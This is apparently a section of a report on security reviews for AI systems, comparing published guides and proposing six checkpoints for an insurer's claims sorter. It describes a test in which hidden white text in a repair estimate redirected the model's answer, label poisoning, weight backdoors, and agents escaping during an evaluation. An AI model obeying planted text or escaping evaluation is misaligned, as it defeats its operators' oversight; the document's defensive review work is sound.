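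## What should a security review check at each stage, and do such reviews work?

The people who approve an AI system need to know what evidence to ask for. Public bodies and security groups have published guides, but none of the main ones is a short checklist that a small team could use without changes.

### The main published guides

The broadest guidance is the 2023 guidelines from the UK's NCSC, the US's CISA and agencies in 16 other countries, which cover design, development, deployment and operation. The guidelines describe an organisation that already does everything well. One line reads, "You apply appropriate access controls to your APIs, models and data". A manager can learn from this what good security involves, but a reviewer would struggle to fail a team on it because the guidelines don't define "appropriate".

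*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually called SP 800-218A, goes into more detail. It adds AI-specific advice to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general guide for software makers. It gives each task a priority and separates firm recommendations from things to consider. Readers also need the SSDF, because for many tasks SP 800-218A adds nothing to it.

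The March 2026 supply-chain guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and its partners centres on ten questions, such as how an organisation verifies that a saved model is not compromised. The questions suit a first meeting with a supplier. The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which defences matter most and refers security staff to more technical documents.

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most specific of the four. It comes from OWASP, an open community that writes free security guides. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements, and a companion wiki suggests audit steps for each. One requirement is to verify that agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". A reviewer can test that, but the requirement sets no maximum interval, so a schedule of once every ten years would pass.

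| Guide | Purpose | Main readers | Level of detail | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC and CISA, 2023 | Principles for the whole life of a system | Providers of AI systems, including managers | General statements | Pass marks; safety and fairness tests |
| Booth and colleagues, 2024 | AI additions to a software security framework | Makers and buyers of generative AI | Numbered tasks with priorities | Deployment and operation; most data management; worked examples |
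| New Zealand's NCSC, 2026 | Supply-chain risks and defences | Organisations that build or buy AI | Ten questions, each with possible defences | Priorities; detailed technical instructions |
| OWASP, AISVS 1.0 | Requirements that someone can test | Developers, security engineers and auditors | 191 requirements at three levels | Governance; a method for assessing risk |

OWASP intends Level 1 for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that process personal data, and Level 3 for systems such as critical infrastructure. The insurer's claims sorter processes personal data, so it belongs at Level 2 or higher, even though only staff use it.

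NIST is working on newer guidance, but most of it is unfinished. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update to the general framework that adds practices for improving security processes over time and making software updates reliable. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but two weeks later its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1 as final.

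NIST's planned set of security controls for fine-tuning predictive models would be the closest match for the insurer's sorter, but NIST (2026) has released only an annotated outline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which uses the US government's new term for AI, lists four more planned sets, including one for developers. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organizes advice on AI under the headings of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The insurer can take ideas from these drafts, but it should base formal checks on finished documents.

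The guides also differ on updates. UK NCSC and CISA tell makers to include automatic updates by default, whereas the SSDF draft favors customer control. The insurer needs that control to follow its own rule, which is to wait a week before installing ordinary releases but handle urgent fixes promptly.

### Turning a recommendation into a check

Under task PW.3.1 in SP 800-218A, organisations should analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. One recommendation under this task is to verify the data's integrity and, when known, its provenance. Booth and colleagues describe their guide as a starting point and "not a checklist", so they don't specify who should do this, when, or what counts as failure.

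Some organisations have tried to make such advice easier to assess. P-SSCRM's *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, part of a framework for software supply chains, suggests asking, "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?" This question can start a discussion, but almost any answer would satisfy it. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, instead splits its requirement for a data inventory into six parts. The inventory must cover training data, fine-tuning data and documents for retrieval, record the data's origin and sensitivity, and be reviewed at least every six months. A team that last reviewed its inventory eight months ago would fail one part, even if it met the other five.

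The insurer can turn PW.3.1 into a check of its own by making five decisions:

1. **What to check:** every record in the claims dataset, including the test claims.
2. **When:** in the hour before a training job starts.
3. **How:** a program recalculates each record's hash and compares it with the list that the data owner signed.
4. **What counts as a pass:** every record is on the list, every hash matches, and every record has a source or is on a signed list of exceptions.
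5. **What happens otherwise:** the vault doesn't give the job a key to the claims.

Two reviewers would now reach the same result, but the check covers less than the original task. It finds records with no source and changes made after the data owner signed the list. It can't find bias or labels that were wrong from the start.

The insurer therefore needs a second check, in which two handlers relabel 300 random claims without seeing the existing labels. The data fails if they find more than 5% of those labels wrong. This is a reasonable test of general quality, but it would miss 15 altered claims among the 20,000 about 80% of the time. Booth and colleagues recommend recording which parts of a model the security practices don't cover. The insurer could note next to the check that it can miss a small number of altered claims, so nobody later reads a pass as proof of clean data.

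### Six checkpoints

The same method gives a set of checkpoints for the whole project. The roles are those the insurer assigned for approval.

| Checkpoint | Red flag | Evidence to ask for | Who checks | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project approval | The project has no named owner or isn't on the register | Purpose and risk level; a reason for each kind of data; a list of likely attackers | Security reviewer and data owner | No owner, or data that nobody can justify |
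| 2. Data intake | No source, licence or record of edits | Source and licence; signed list of hashes; quarantine scan; second labels for a sample | Data owner | An unexplained change, or too many wrong labels |
| 3. Model and library intake | An unknown publisher, a model file that can run code, or a library with no fixed version | Commit, hashes and any signature; scans and a run in isolation; AIBOM, SBOM and lock file | Security reviewer, or an engineer who didn't choose the component | Unexpected code or connections, a wrong hash, or an ordinary library release less than a week old |
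| 4. Before training | A shared or personal key, or a job that can reach the internet | New hash comparison; the key's permissions; a test connection from inside the job; deletion plan; list of future users | Security reviewer | A changed file, unnecessary access, or a test connection that succeeds |
| 5. Before release | A single overall score, or tests by the builders alone | Pass marks set in advance; results for each type of claim; attacks on the whole system; a shutdown drill | Independent tester, then risk acceptor | A missed pass mark, exposure of another customer's data, or a failed drill |
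| 6. After each change | The live version differs from the approved one | Record of the change; new hashes; repeated tests and saved attacks; a working older version | System owner and security reviewer | A worse result, or no way to restore the older version |

At model intake, the reviewer needs more than the publisher's description. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends looking at the account's history and earlier models, checking which base model the publisher started from, and recording the approved version in the model inventory. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signatures as a way to verify a model's provenance and authenticity. A signed model still needs to be scanned.

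The review should check the list of future users before training, because the list is hard to act on later. If the team discovers after training that half the intended users aren't allowed to see the training data, it may have to train the model again.

Teams often put off two parts of the checkpoint after each change until something goes wrong. SP 800-218A recommends retesting a model whenever the team retrains it or adds a data source, and setting criteria in advance for withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier version. It also suggests preparing to continue the work by other means, which for the insurer means sorting claims by hand.

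### Automation and a minimum for a team of five

Booth and colleagues write that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing AI model development. Many of the checks are well suited to automation because they compare one record with another.

| Checkpoint | What a program can check | What a person has to judge | Minimum for a team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project approval | Missing entries in the register | Whether the project needs the data | One page naming the owner, the data and someone who can refuse |
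| 2. Data intake | Hashes, duplicates and missing sources | Whether the source is honest and the labels are right | Recorded source, signed hashes, and second labels for 100 records |
| 3. Model and library intake | File formats, versions, release dates and known flaws | Whether the publisher is genuine and any extra code is safe | Weights-only files, a fixed commit, a lock file and a one-week wait |
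| 4. Before training | Hashes, permissions, connections and keys left in code | Whether the job needs its access | A separate short-lived key, a hash comparison and blocked outside connections |
| 5. Before release | Scores for each group, and saved attacks | New attacks, and whether the remaining risk is worth taking | Scores for each group, and a day of attacks by someone who didn't build the system |
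| 6. After each change | Changed files and repeated tests | Whether the change needs a full review | Saved tests, and the previous version ready to restore |

In a team of five, two engineers could build the system, a third person could look after the data, a fourth could review and test, and a manager could accept the risk. SP 800-218A calls for a qualified reviewer who wasn't involved in the design, so the fourth person has to stay out of the design work even when the engineers are busy.

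The minimum leaves out the monitored run in isolation, backdoor scans and tests that try to extract training data. A team that fine-tunes a chatbot on customer records should add the extraction tests, because otherwise users could discover a leak before the team does. A team that can't avoid files containing code should add the isolated run.

Automated checks also need protection. If an engineer can edit both the training job and the program that checks it, anyone who steals that engineer's account can switch the check off. The team should require a second person's approval for any change to the checks and set up an alert for when somebody disables one.

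### The insurer's completed review

The following results are invented, but they show how the checkpoints might work for the claims sorter.

| Checkpoint | First result | What the reviewers found | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project approval | Failed | Nobody could say why the sorter needed medical notes | Passed without the notes |
| 2. Data intake | Failed | 70 claims had label changes that nobody could explain | Passed after repair |
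| 3. Model and library intake | Failed | One of 214 libraries was two days old | Passed with the previous version |
| 4. Before training | Passed | All hashes matched, and the test connection was blocked | Passed |
| 5. Before release | Failed | Hidden text in a repair estimate changed the sorter's answer | Passed after a change of design |
| 6. After the first retraining | Failed | The score on farm vehicles fell from 31 to 24 out of 40 | Old version still in use |

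The data failure took the longest to repair. When labelling finished, the data owner had signed a list with a hash for each labelled claim. Two weeks later, a program compared the dataset with the list and found that 360 of the 20,000 claims didn't match. The edit log showed that 290 of the differences were corrections a supervisor had approved. Someone using an account that three contractors shared had changed the other 70 claims from "needs more documents" to "routine".

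The data owner stopped the work. The changes could have been fraud or a contractor's attempt to tidy the labels, and it was impossible to tell from the log, which recorded only the shared account. The insurer saved a copy of the altered data for an investigation and restored the original labels. Two handlers then sorted the 70 claims again without seeing either set of labels. They chose the original label for 58 and "routine" for 12.

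The security reviewer cancelled the shared account and gave each contractor a separate one that could change only the claims assigned to that person. The data owner signed a new list, and this time all 20,000 claims matched. In the separate sample of 300, the handlers found nine wrong labels, or 3%, within the 5% limit, so the data passed.

Before release, the independent tester added white text to a repair estimate, stating that an investigator had already approved the claim. The sorter changed its answer from "investigator" to "routine" in seven of ten runs. After the engineers told the model to ignore such statements, it still changed its answer in two of ten runs, which was a failure under the rule they had agreed.

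They then stopped giving the sorter the garage's free text. It now receives only amounts and part numbers, and the software rejects any part number that isn't in the manufacturer's catalogue, so the planted text can no longer reach the model. Removing the free text changed the training data, so the team had to repeat the checks before training as well as those before release. Accuracy fell from 95% to 94.3%, just above the 94% pass mark the team had set before testing.

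The drop on farm vehicles after retraining could easily be chance, since there were only 40 test claims. But the old version still works, so the insurer loses little by keeping it while the team collects more farm claims.

### Three real attacks in hindsight

The checkpoints would have had mixed results against the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Checks that could have prevented it | Checks that would have limited it | What the checks could have missed |
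|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | A ban on loading scripts, which would have closed one of the two routes | Data intake on machines without credentials; separate keys with few permissions | The flaw in the software that read the dataset's settings |
| LiteLLM compromise, for companies using the library | Fixed versions with hashes, or the one-week wait | Builds without secrets; keys with few permissions | The malicious Trivy scanner, if a team checked only the libraries in its finished program |
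| Malicious model files | Checks of the publisher's history, the file format and the chat template | A run in isolation; agents that can't run commands | A backdoor in the weights of a well-made file |

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, after training and before any release, so a team that checked its network only before training could have missed the danger. Before testing any agent, the insurer should repeat the checks on keys and outside connections and confirm who can pause the test.

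LiteLLM's October compromise shows that reviews "after each change" have to cover more than changes to the model and its code. Such a review would have covered the relaxed approval rule only if the team counted a change to its release rules as a change to the system.

Whether an intake check would have caught the malicious models depends on what it covered. The University of Oxford advises treating a vague or missing model description as a warning sign, but that wouldn't have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, which had copied the real description. A reviewer who followed the link from OpenAI's website would have reached the genuine model. Running more scanners would have helped less, since several had missed the November files.

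The checkpoints draw on published accounts of these same attacks, so they were likely to do well against them. The comparison also assumes that a busy team would have carried out every check properly. A fairer test would apply today's list, unchanged, to attacks that come to light next year.

### Studies of secure development and checklists

The guides offer little evidence that following them works. NIST writes that the SSDF's practices "should help" software producers reduce the number of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that sending teams AISVS questions early led to fewer redesigns and less repair work. Blueinfy is a security consultancy describing its own projects, and it gives no numbers or comparison group.

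Better studies exist for ordinary software. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code containing vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the code and its flaws, brought no significant further improvement.

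This is good evidence for giving a named person the job of looking for security problems, and it suggests that the wording of the list matters less. But the experiment tested only whether people notice flaws while reading code. We can't infer much from it about automated checks, such as a program that blocks a training job from starting when a hash is wrong, because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

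Studies of finished software are harder to interpret. Windows Vista, the first version of Windows developed fully under Microsoft's secure-development process, had 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in its first year, about 45% fewer than the 119 for Windows XP. But Microsoft made this comparison itself, and much else changed between the two versions.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) compared packages on PyPI and npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, using automated scores for practices such as code review. The models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. This is probably because popular packages tend to have better practices and also attract more people looking for flaws, not because good practices create vulnerabilities.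 Counts of developers' posts about AI security have the same problem.

A proper trial for AI projects would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of organisations have a serious AI security incident each year, and that the six checkpoints cut this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

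organisations in each group, or about 860 in total. They would also have to make sure that the group with checkpoints didn't appear less secure simply because it noticed more of its incidents. None of the four guides reports a trial of this kind.

A single organisation can still measure part of the effect. Several times a year, the insurer's security reviewer could plant harmless faults, such as a changed label, a fake key in a notebook or an outdated library, and count how many the checkpoints catch. If they catch seven of ten, the team knows which three it needs to get better at catching. The result applies only to similar faults, and the reviewer has to remove all the planted ones afterwards.

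### Box-ticking, stale lists, cost and unknown attacks

Critics often say that reviews turn into box-ticking, and some audit steps do encourage it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to look for version-controlled policies, formal sign-off from leadership and staff training logs. These show that someone is responsible, but an organisation could have all of them and still run a poisoned model.

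Surgery is a useful comparison because researchers have measured patients' outcomes. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted such checklists, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, and the hospitals differed in many ways. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that people have done every check they tick off on a form. The insurer can make box-ticking harder by asking for results instead of statements, such as by having the reviewer try the cancelled key to confirm that it no longer works.

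Lists also go out of date. SP 800-218A still refers readers to the 2023 edition of OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, but the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition in September, along with a separate standard for controlling agents. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks that now focuses on agents. NIST reports that stability was a theme at a January workshop on its AI cybersecurity profile, because organisations can't easily follow guidance that keeps changing.

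This is a good reason to review the list every six months, but not to go without one. Shared keys, libraries without fixed versions and warnings that staff dismissed all contributed to this year's incidents, and none of these weaknesses is new. The insurer should record the version of every outside standard it uses. OWASP warns that its requirement numbers may change between versions, so a note of only "C9.4.3 passed" could later refer to a different requirement.

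Cost is a more serious objection for small teams. If each of the 191 AISVS requirements took half an hour, one person would need about 96 hours, or nearly 13 working days. Many wouldn't apply to the insurer's sorter, such as those for agents, but finding that out also takes time. Whether a review is worth the money depends on how much it reduces the chance of a loss:

reduction needed to break even = cost of the review ÷ cost of the incident

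If a review costs £8,000 and a serious breach would cost £400,000, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that breach by two percentage points. Nobody has measured the reduction, but even a small one would cover the cost of cheap automated checks, such as fixed versions and blocked connections. Two weeks of manual review is harder to justify for a tool that summarises public reports.

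Checklists are weakest against new attacks. Scanners and lists of red flags mostly look for signs of known methods, and an attacker can read the same public guides as the insurer. Limits on access still help because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. A working older version lets the team recover from damage it doesn't yet understand, but it can't undo a data leak. If a backdoor only changes "investigator" to "routine" on a few claims a year, the sorter could pass all six checkpoints.
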